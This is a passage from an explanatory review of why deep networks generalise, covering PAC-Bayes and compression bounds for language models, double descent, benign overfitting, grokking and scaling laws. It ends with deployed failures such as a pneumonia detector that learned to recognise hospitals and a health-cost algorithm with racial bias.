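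On a new input, this stored noise is unrelated to the input's own noise. With 1,000 times as many noisy coordinates as examples, it typically changes the score by only about one point, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training input, the stored noise matches the input's noise and adds about 32 points. Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels and the informative coordinates, changes the score to roughly $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets all of these altered examples wrong.

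The noise is symmetric, so the altered dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share $\delta$ of unlucky datasets, but the excluded datasets must be the same for every classifier. Each classifier fails on a different altered dataset, and together these make up far more than a share $\delta$. The bound therefore has to cover a classifier that is almost always right on new data but always wrong on an ordinary-looking dataset, so the gap it allows between the two error rates is nearly 1.

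Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two nested spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them, although it did well on new points. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple boundary with tiny irregularities around the training examples, which rarely affect new inputs but make uniform convergence fail.

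The proof concerns artificial examples, so it does not show that uniform convergence fails for an ordinary image classifier. It also leaves open whether such bounds could work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Nor does it rule out other methods, such as algorithmic stability, which measures how much the learned function changes when one training example changes. We can also get a good bound for an altered classifier by setting the weights on the noisy coordinates to zero, which leaves few parameters, but this doesn't explain why the original classifier generalises.

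*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the result does not contradict a classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning in classification. The theorem concerns whether a learning problem is learnable in general, whereas the puzzle about deep learning is why one algorithm does well on one source of data.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for perturbed networks

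PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how precisely the training data had to determine the parameters. Before seeing the data, somebody chooses a probability distribution $P$ over all parameter settings. Training then produces a second distribution, $Q$, concentrated on settings that fit the data. To classify an input, the network draws a new setting from $Q$ each time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(Q\Vert P)$, the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ under $Q$, measures how far training has moved from $P$. A simple form of the bound is

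$$R(Q) \le R_{\text{emp}}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\Vert P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

If $P$ gives every function in a finite set the same probability and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is $\ln|H|$, as in the first bound. If $Q$ covers a region that contains a thousandth of $P$'s probability, the divergence can be as low as $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 7. The bound is therefore much tighter for a network that still works after large random changes to its parameters.

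Dziugaite and Roy used this idea to obtain what they believed were the first explicit, non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained ordinary networks on the two groups of digits, then replaced each parameter with a normal distribution centred on its trained value. They centred $P$ on the random values from which training had started. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths of the distributions to minimise the bound, which made the distributions as wide as possible without causing too many training errors.

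For the network with 600 hidden units, the divergence was 5,144 (about 7,400 bits), or less than a fiftieth of a bit for each of its 471,000 parameters. A sharper version of the formula bounded the error at 16.1%, whereas the simple version would give about 24%. The measured test error was 3.4% for the perturbed network and 1.8% for the original. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. When the labels were random, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, so this method distinguishes learning from memorising.

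Later bounds are closer to the measured error. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports error bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks on MNIST, one of the easiest image benchmarks. The networks' test errors were 0.8% to 1.0%, so the bounds are still around ten times the measured error. According to *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), Than and Phan's *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) obtains non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks by dividing up the data in a way fixed in advance.

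### Compression bounds for language models

Language models add two difficulties. The tokens in a document are not independent, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats each document as one example. The cross-entropy loss also has no upper limit, so a single token with a predicted probability near zero could dominate the average loss. To prevent this, the paper mixes the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the vocabulary. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits.

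Their bound is a version of the one for finite sets:

$$R(h) \le R_{\text{emp}}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the range of possible losses and $P(h)$ is the weight the researchers give each function $h$ before seeing the data. A function that takes $C$ bits to describe gets a weight of roughly $2^{-C}$, so the term $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about $0.69\,C$.

The model was GPT-2 small, an OpenAI design with 124 million parameters. An ordinary trained copy takes far too many bits to describe, so Lotfi and colleagues trained the model in a compressible form from the start. They used a random number generator to produce the initial parameters and a fixed set of directions, so anyone can reproduce both from a short seed. Training adjusted only a short list of numbers that specify how far to move along those directions, using a LoRA-style addition to some of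 the layers. They then rounded and compressed these numbers to get a short description of the whole model.

The bound on this compressed model's loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured 10.53 on held-out text. In perplexity terms, the bound is equivalent to choosing among about 4,500 equally likely tokens, compared with about 50,000 for guessing. The model often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 small had a much better measured loss of 4.35 bits, equivalent to about 20 tokens, but its bound of 70.76 bits was useless because it was far worse than random guessing.

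Counting tokens instead of documents gives far more examples, which allows a longer description of the model. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used this approach with a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens to bound the error of Meta's LLaMA2 models, after rounding their parameters to about two bits each. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the bound was 4.28 bits per token, and the model's top prediction for the next token was wrong at most 47.5% of the time.

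However, this approach gives a narrower guarantee. It bounds the model's error in predicting new next tokens that the source might supply for contexts already in the dataset. It doesn't cover new contexts, which are what users provide. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts have several plausible continuations, so memorising the one in the dataset is not enough to predict well. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the bounded quantity also had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but it is not part of the guarantee.

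The table compares the main bounds with measured errors. The measured figures for LLaMA2 are rough estimates, obtained by subtracting the gap the formula gives for two bits per parameter.

| Model | Quantity | Bound | Measured | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, randomly perturbed | Error on new images, two classes | 16.1% | 3.4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | Bits per token, new documents | 12.12 | 10.53 | 15.62 |
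| GPT-2 small, ordinary | Bits per token, new documents | 70.76 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded to two bits | Next-token error, contexts in the dataset | 47.5% | about 41% | 99.99% |
| LLaMA2-70B, rounded to two bits | Next-token error, contexts in the dataset | 58.3% | about 38% | 99.99% |

The larger LLaMA2 model probably has the lower error but gets the worse guarantee, because its longer description adds about 20 percentage points to the bound instead of 6. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that improves with model size if training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The ratio of parameters to tokens then stays constant, while in larger models the loss varies less and rounding the parameters raises it less.

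Another approach counts the features in a model's internal activity instead of its parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 13.60 bits on the loss of Google's Gemma-2B. The measured loss was 6.43 bits, and guessing would give 17.97. For GPT-2 small, the bound was 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples, but with 32,000 it was 20.11, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends bounds of this general kind to RLVR.

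### Fragile measures

A held-out test usually gives a much tighter limit on error than any of these theorems, so their main appeal is as explanations. Dziugaite told Communications of the ACM that performance on held-out data is precise but explains almost nothing. For example, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares two small additions to a model, one taking a thousand bits to describe and the other a million. If both make the same number of errors on held-out data, the test gives them the same guarantee, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound also takes their complexity into account.

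A measure of complexity that explains generalisation should stay roughly the same when a change in training leaves the network's performance unaffected. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many popular measures fail this test, including the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Test error barely changed when they switched from plain gradient descent with momentum to Adam, another common training algorithm, or when they then reduced Adam's step size to a tenth. But the path norm fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1 with the first change and rose back above 100,000 with the second.

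Many modern networks rescale their internal signals, so multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the predictions the same. Zhang and Louis prove that, with a suitable training schedule, the weights of such a network can grow without limit while the network computes the same function at every step. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then grows too.

PAC-Bayes measures were less sensitive to training settings, but a leading one had nearly the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn. Zhang and Louis also criticise compression bounds for image classifiers, because the complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set and most of the bound came from the compressed network's large training error. The GPT-2 results fit this criticism, since the compressed model's measured loss accounts for most of the 12.12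 bits.

One measure did better, a bound based on the probability that a network with random parameters fits the training set. The bound rises as this probability falls, and it ranked two-class versions of the three datasets correctly. However, Zhang and Louis calculated the probability with an approximation based on infinitely wide networks, which leaves out the choice of training algorithm and how real networks learn features. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to the network a developer deploys.

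A defender of the fragile measures could argue that a good measure should respond to training settings, because they affect which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis accept this when the network's predictions change, and object only to large changes in a measure when the predictions stay the same. A fragile bound is still valid if it was derived correctly, but a jump in its value is evidence that it depends on something other than the cause of good generalisation.

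### A separate bound for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a measure of complexity specific to each trained network, which depends on how many directions the network's internal features use. Their bound on the gap between test and training loss is $\sqrt{D/n}$, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is a total over all the layers. Each layer contributes to $D$ the number of its input features plus the number of its units, multiplied by the effective number of directions in which those features vary. If 1,000 features feed a layer of 1,000 units but vary in only 10 directions, that layer contributes 20,000 to $D$, although it has a million weights. With 50,000 examples, that layer alone would give a bound of about 0.63 before the omitted constants and factors,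 so the bound can be much tighter than one based on counting parameters and still be too loose to give a useful guarantee.

Li and Xu claim guarantees that are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones. In their experiments, the complexity fell as networks grew, which matches the observation that larger networks often generalise better. But the theory covers only fully connected networks, and its unconditional version depends on the unknown source of the data as well as the training set. A second version needs only the training set, if the features in the sample adequately represent those in the source. Li and Xu describe verifying this condition as an open problem. The theory is a promising account of which property matters, but it cannot yet be used to calculate a reliable error rate for a deployed network.

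### The same source and the same labels

Even an exact bound would apply only to data from the training source. Dziugaite and Roy assume that the training examples are drawn independently from one source, and they bound the error on further draws from it. A bound for a classifier trained on the census employees' digits would give no guarantee for the students' digits, on which Grother measured four times as many errors. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that real datasets are not samples from a single fixed distribution.

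The theorems take as given both the inputs and the labels that come from the source. Dziugaite and Roy define each draw as a pair of an input and a label, and an error as a prediction that differs from that label.

Suppose again that open-topped nines make up 1% of the images, that clerks record 60% of them as fours, and that all other labels are correct. A network that reads every open-topped nine as a four, and makes no other mistakes, disagrees with 0.4% of the recorded labels, while a network that reads every image correctly disagrees with 0.6%. A perfect bound would therefore give an error rate of 0.4% for the first network, whose true error rate is 1%, and 0.6% for the second, which makes no errors. Adding the share of wrong labels, 0.6%, to the first network's 0.4% gives a valid limit of 1%, but somebody would have to measure that share by checking the labels against a better source.

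## Explanations of why trained networks generalise

A network is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit its training data in many different ways. Many of the functions it could learn would fit every training example but fail on new ones. Training usually avoids these functions, and researchers have looked for the reason in the training procedure, the design of the networks and the data.

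### Gradient descent and the smallest solution

In linear regression with more unknowns than equations, a training procedure can favour one solution over others that fit equally well. For example, a model that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ might be trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5. Any pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits this example, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

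If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them in the ratio 1 to 2, because the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of the input (1, 2). Training therefore ends at (1, 2). This pair has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit, at 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

The same thing happens with any number of weights. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and $y$ the answers. The gradient is $X^\top(Xw - y)$, a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a sum. Any other solution has the form $w + v$ with $Xv = 0$, which means that $v$ is at right angles to every training input and therefore to $w$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

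$$\lVert w+v\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent therefore finds the smallest solution, even though the loss doesn't penalise large weights. This solution relies mostly on features that vary a lot, because they can produce a given output with small weights. The solution also depends on the starting point, because a model that starts at (5, 0) already fits the example and never moves.

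Networks with several layers have a further tendency, which appears even in a chain of two weights whose product $p$ should equal some target $s$. If both weights start at the same tiny value and the steps are very small, the product follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(s - p)$$

At first $p$ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$, so a pattern three times as strong takes about a third as long to emerge. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews exact solutions of this kind for deep networks without non-linear units. It also cites evidence that ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, which agrees with the experiments in which networks learned common patterns before they memorised wrong labels.

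However, gradient descent may not be necessary for good generalisation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Random sampling becomes too slow as the training set grows, so this test is practical only on small problems, and gradient descent could still matter in large ones.

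### Counting the settings that fit

If randomly chosen networks that fit the data generalise well, most of the settings that fit must generalise well. Counting settings suggests why. In a network with 30 on/off switches, about a million settings produce a simple function that depends on only 10 of them, because the other 20 can be in any position. Only one setting produces a function that depends on all 30.

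Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for networks with continuous weights. Their networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. The trained network has $D$ layers of $W$ units, and its weights lie within a fixed range. They model training as a random choice among all the weight settings that fit the data to within a small tolerance. Their main assumption is that a much smaller network, with $d$ layers of $w$ units, could represent the true function.

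The proof first embeds the small network in the large one. In each layer, $w$ units copy the small network, so the weights between them must be close to particular values. The remaining units get negative constants and almost no input from the copy, which keeps their output at zero. The weights leading out of these units can take any value, because they only multiply zero. With $W = 1{,}000$ and $w = 10$, this leaves 990,000 of the million weights in a typical layer free.

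Roughly $wWD$ parameters are constrained. If each has to fall within a fraction $1/q$ of its range, the hidden copies fill about $q^{-wWD}$ of the parameter space. A network that is wrong on a share $t$ of new inputs has a chance of at most $e^{-tn}$ of fitting $n$ independent examples, so bad networks that happen to fit fill at most that fraction of the space on average. The chance of picking one is therefore no more than about $e^{-tn}\,q^{wWD}$, which becomes small once

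$$t > \frac{wWD \ln q}{n}$$

The error rate therefore depends on the size of the smallest network that could do the task, even though the procedure isn't given that size. Counting all the parameters would replace $wWD$ with $W^2D$, which is 100 times larger in this example. The bound is still very loose, since with ten layers and $\ln q = 10$ it falls below 100% only for training sets of more than a million examples. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic, and nobody knows how small a network could be and still distinguish cats from dogs.

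They also allow an adversary to corrupt $m$ of the $n$ training labels, which the network must still fit. The small network no longer fits the data, so the proof adds a narrow spike to it at each corrupted example. The spikes take up about $m/D$ extra units in each layer, and the bound becomes, up to a constant,

$$\frac{W(wD + m)\ln q}{n}$$

The corrupted labels add the product of the network's width, the corrupted share and $\ln q$ to the bound. For a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand is enough to make the bound useless. The ResNet-34 in Liu and colleagues' experiments still classified 87% of test images correctly after training with 20% of the labels randomised, so the theorem explains very little of the tolerance that real networks show. Some weakness is unavoidable because the adversary may choose systematic errors, such as labelling every open-topped nine a four, but the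 network would then make mistakes in proportion to the corrupted share, not a thousand times as many. For a constant corrupted share, the guarantee gets slowly worse as the training set grows.

Wilson uses the same general idea to explain why enlarging a network often helps. He argues that as parameters are added, the settings that both fit the data and generalise well take up a growing share of parameter space, and he cites measurements in which the data determined fewer directions in that space for larger trained networks. He calls the reason for this a fascinating open question.

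### Structure in natural data

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no preference among functions can help with every possible dataset, so an explanation of generalisation also has to mention the data. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, accept that gradient descent favours functions with small weights, but object that this doesn't explain why such functions generalise. They argue that these functions generalise because natural images are mostly smooth. Brightness usually changes little between neighbouring pixels within an object and jumps at the object's edge.

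This pattern holds at many scales. Batterman and Woodward describe measurements that Ruderman and Bialek made on photographs of trees, rocks and a stream. The power of the contrast at spatial frequency $k$ fell as $A/k^{2-\eta}$, where $A$ and $\eta$ are constants. If $\eta$ is small, detail twice as fine has roughly a quarter of the power, whether the detail is a branch or a leaf. Most images are also unambiguous (few animals look halfway between a cat and a dog), which makes the classes easier to separate.

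Other kinds of data have their own regularities. In text, word frequencies follow a power law, and both sentences and images are made of parts that contain smaller parts. Simon and colleagues suggest that this shared structure partly explains why one learning method works on seemingly unrelated tasks. They also describe image generators with quite different designs that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random input. This suggests that the data largely determined what the generators learned, although the designs may also share some biases.

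Besides smooth images, generalisation requires labels that depend on the image in a way that suits the network. When Zhang and colleagues randomised the labels of CIFAR-10, the photographs were as smooth as before, but the networks learned nothing that helped them classify new ones. Batterman and Woodward argue that relations among groups of three or more pixels distinguish the classes and that networks learn these relations. Their detailed evidence is about images, so it is less clear which structure matters most for language.

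### Double descent

Any theory of generalisation has to explain double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can first fit the training set exactly, and then falls again. Readers of older textbooks would expect only the first fall and the rise.

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are $n = 100$ training examples with independent, equally strong, normally distributed features, and the answers contain random noise with variance 1. A standard calculation shows that fitting this noise increases the squared error on new inputs by $p/(n-p-1)$ when the number of features $p$ is below $n-1$, and by $n/(p-n-1)$ for the smallest solution when $p$ is above $n+1$.

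| Features | Extra error from fitting noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With about 100 features, essentially one solution fits, and its weights must be large enough to fit the noise. Many solutions fit with 1,000 features, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads the noise over many tiny weights. But choosing that solution also shrinks the weights that carry the signal, in this example to an average of only a tenth of their true values. Adding features therefore gives a real improvement only if they carry new information or if the signal is concentrated in a few strong features.

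Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. Wilson traces it back to at least 1989 and shows it in both a linear model and an 18-layer convolutional network whose layers he made progressively wider.

### When fitting wrong labels is harmless

A model can sometimes fit every wrong label in its training set and still do almost as well as possible on new inputs. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 that it can happen in linear regression. Benign overfitting requires many directions in which the inputs vary only slightly, which the model can use to fit individual examples without affecting its other predictions.

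The linear classifier that Nagarajan and Kolter used against uniform convergence can illustrate this. With correct labels, its informative coordinates add 4 points to the score of the right class. If a random 20% of the training labels are wrong, they cancel some of the right ones, and the 4 points shrink to 2.4. On a mislabelled training example, those 2.4 points count against the recorded label, but the example's own stored noise adds about 32 points in its favour, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label. On a new input, the stored noise shifts the score randomly by only about one point, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

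That calculation assumes 1,000 noisy coordinates for each training example. With 100 per example, the stored noise moves the score of a new input by about three points. The error rate is about 11% when all the labels are correct and 23% when a fifth are wrong, so the overfitting is no longer benign.

Systematic errors are harmful however many weak directions there are, because the mislabelled examples share an informative feature, such as the gap at the top of an open-topped nine.

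Madhow and Wang cite evidence that real networks which fit noisy labels typically show "tempered overfitting", which adds some error but is not disastrous. With 40% of the labels randomised, for example, Liu and colleagues' network was seven points less accurate after plain training than after training that discouraged memorisation.

Wilson argues that benign overfitting is easy to understand once one accepts that a model able to fit noise can still generalise well. His example is a polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$ and a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, uses higher powers only when the data require them, and can still fit pure noise. He calls this preference for simpler solutions a soft inductive bias because it makes complicated solutions less likely without excluding them. He also reproduced Zhang and colleagues' experiment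 on partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than modern deep learning. Its accuracy on new images also declined gradually as the share of altered labels rose.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training set quickly, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly starts to get them right. Researchers first reported it in small networks trained on some of the entries in arithmetic tables, such as tables for addition on a clock face. The training loss was close to zero long before the networks could fill in the missing entries.

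The regression example suggests a mechanism. A model that starts at (5, 0) already fits its one training example, so training leaves its weights unchanged. With a weight decay of 0.001, which pulls all the weights gently towards zero, the model moves along the line of solutions until it is very close to (1, 2). If (1, 2) is the true rule, predictions for new inputs improve while the training error stays almost at zero. In this example, the movement is about 5,000 times slower than the initial fitting. Simon and colleagues describe the same two stages for networks in general, where training with very weak weight decay first minimises the loss and then reduces the weights.

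Grokking is hard to explain by only counting the parameter settings that fit the training data, because the network spends a long time at a setting that fits but generalises poorly. It also complicates the advice to stop training early. Longer training made networks worse when photographs were randomly mislabelled, but in grokking it makes them generalise. Even with correct held-out labels, a developer can distinguish the two cases only after they have happened.

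### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists simplify a network by treating the number of units in a layer as infinite, as physicists often do with the molecules in a gas. The result depends on how they scale the output, which is a sum over all $N$ units. If they multiply the sum by $1/\sqrt N$, each unit needs to change by only about $1/\sqrt N$ to change the output by 1, because the small changes add up. With a million units, that is 0.001 per unit.

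In what Simon and colleagues call the lazy regime, the features inside the network barely change from their initial state. Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features, so theorists can accurately calculate the network's average error on a given task. Real networks learn new features, however, and the lazy theory often overestimates how much data they need.

If theorists multiply by $1/N$ instead, each unit has to change by about 1, and the network does learn features. This "rich" regime is harder to analyse, but it has led to a practical rule for adjusting settings such as the step size as a network gets wider. Developers can tune the settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one, which avoids expensive trial runs. However, the rule doesn't predict what the large network will learn.

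### Scaling laws

The most successful quantitative predictions about large models come from scaling laws, which describe how the loss on new data falls as developers add data, parameters or computing power. For a sufficiently large language model trained on $n$ tokens, a typical law for the average loss per token is

$$L(n) = E + \frac{B}{n^\beta} = \sum_k s_k\,L_k(n)$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and developers estimate $B$ and $\beta$ from smaller training runs. If $\beta$ is 0.3, training on ten times as much text halves the part of the loss above $E$. The sum on the right is the same average loss broken down by kind of text, where $s_k$ is the share of tokens of kind $k$ and $L_k$ is the average loss on them.

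A scaling law predicts a model's average loss but not its loss on any one subject. Suppose one token in 10,000 is about a particular drug, and the loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 5. The average rises by 0.0004, which a slight improvement elsewhere would hide. A developer could therefore predict the average loss almost perfectly and have no warning that the model had become much worse on that drug.

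Simon and colleagues report that nobody can reliably predict the exponent $\beta$ in realistic settings without first training models. One candidate explanation for the exponent is that the frequencies of patterns in the data follow a power law. Suppose the $k$-th most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.5}$, and a model learns every pattern it encounters often enough. Eight times as much data then lets it learn four times as many patterns, which halves the loss from those it has not learned, so $\beta$ is 1/3. If this explanation is right, the model learns common patterns first and the rare ones contribute little to the average loss, so a system can have a good average loss long before it learns the barred seven.

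### The dispute over how much researchers understand

Wilson writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He argues that double descent, benign overfitting and the success of overparameterised networks all appear in simpler models, and that long-established bounds based on compression can describe them. He lists other aspects of deep learning as less well understood, including the ability of networks to learn their own features, which helps them far more than it helps most other methods.

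Simon and colleagues seem more pessimistic about the present, since they say understanding "remains primitive" and theory has little influence on how people train networks. They are more optimistic about the future, and propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict averages over a network's weights and errors, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule.

Their evidence includes some precise regularities. In a valley of the loss with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers compute the gradient from the whole training set at each step, the largest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ (200 for a step size of 0.01) and stays there. Theorists can now explain why it stays there, but not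 why it rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues disagree with Wilson less than the titles of their papers suggest. They accept that a preference for simple functions is probably part of why trained networks generalise, and cite Wilson for it, but they want to know how the architecture, the data and the training steps produce that preference. This is the harder problem, because describing a solution as simple after training does not predict which solution training will find.

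*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on Simon and colleagues' paper, is more sceptical. Its author thinks the paper makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be useful or broad. The only notable application the author accepts is the rule for transferring settings between networks, and even that can be derived from experiments or a simple toy model. The author adds that learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm inside any particular network, so it could not be used to audit one. Shortly afterwards, the same author dismissed the older programme of generalisation bounds in *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post about Nagarajan and Kolter's result.

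A few days after the review, its author decided it had been a little too harsh. The author had since read more about infinitely wide networks and found a longer tradition of cumulative work, with predictions that experiments had confirmed, but still thought that a theory of why overparameterised networks generalise was far from established.

If understanding means being able to predict a network's error beforehand, the sceptics have the stronger case for now. Theorists can predict it for linear models and lazy networks. For a full-sized network, they mostly extrapolate from smaller ones, and the extrapolation covers only inputs from the same source as the training data.

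### Average error and single predictions

Even a perfect theory of average error would not predict what a network does with a given input. Two networks that classify digits, each wrong on 1% of images, can disagree on up to 2% of them. Wilson describes another example. When researchers train the same network several times from different starting points, they can often connect the results by a curve through parameter space along which the training loss stays close to zero. Networks at different points on the curve make different predictions for some test inputs, and the training loss is no basis for choosing between them.

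Batterman and Woodward draw the same distinction. They want to explain why networks in general succeed on images, and they say that explaining why a particular network makes one decision rather than another is a very different task. For example, researchers who knew a good deal about average losses did not foresee that fine-tuning a model on insecure code would change its answers about unrelated subjects.

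*Neural Expansion* (2026) tries to explain individual classifications. The method moves in a straight line from a training image towards another image and records how far it can go before the network's classification changes. If the classification stays the same all the way to a test image, the training image "covers" the test image, and the paper attributes the test image's classification to that coverage. In a small MNIST network, the average distance grew during training and had a correlation of 0.99 with test accuracy. This is weak evidence that the growing distance caused the improvement in accuracy, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily over ten epochs are highly correlated.

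The method also can't predict the network's answer in advance. Checking whether the coverage reaches a test image means running the trained network on every point along the line, including the test image itself. A developer who wants to know how the network will classify a barred seven still has to run it on one. The method may help explain an answer that the network has already given.

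## Failures observed in deployed systems

Developers usually test a system before release, often on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A system can do well on this kind of test and still fail with patients or users. In the cases below, researchers or the developer investigated what went wrong.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a shortcut in X-rays similar to the serial numbers in the RVL-CDIP benchmark. The researchers trained convolutional networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept images from an Indiana hospital network for testing. Doctors never used these networks on patients, but the researchers could vary the training data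 to find the cause.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unwell to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled them also counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on the Indiana images. (Here, AUC is the chance that an image with pneumonia outscores one without.) Much of the 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data were from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images were from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with ties counting as half, therefore has an AUC of about

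$$\frac{0.91 + 0.80}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

Despite the drop in AUC to 0.815, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when each was tested separately. The combined test was misleading because it was the only one in which the network could gain by telling the hospitals apart.

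To confirm the cause, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
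| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the combined test as the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, which is strong evidence that the network used the shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made it worse elsewhere is weaker, because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error for the two scores, 0.641 and 0.732, overlap.

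Removing the shortcut would be difficult. A separate network correctly identified which hospital more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images came from. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but in a sample of NIH images, nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

The same problem can arise when a network is trained and tested at one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use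 the type of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

A network that relies on certain shortcuts could do well even when tested at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is often visible in the X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube, do well wherever doctors use the same treatment, and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

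### Health costs as a measure of illness

A model can also fail when all its labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

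The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. As a hypothetical example, suppose it spends $1,000 per chronic condition in one group and $700 in another. A model that predicts cost perfectly would then give a patient with ten conditions in the second group the same score as a patient with seven in the first. More data would only make the model reproduce this difference more precisely. Testing the model on held-out costs would not reveal the problem, because those costs contain the same difference.

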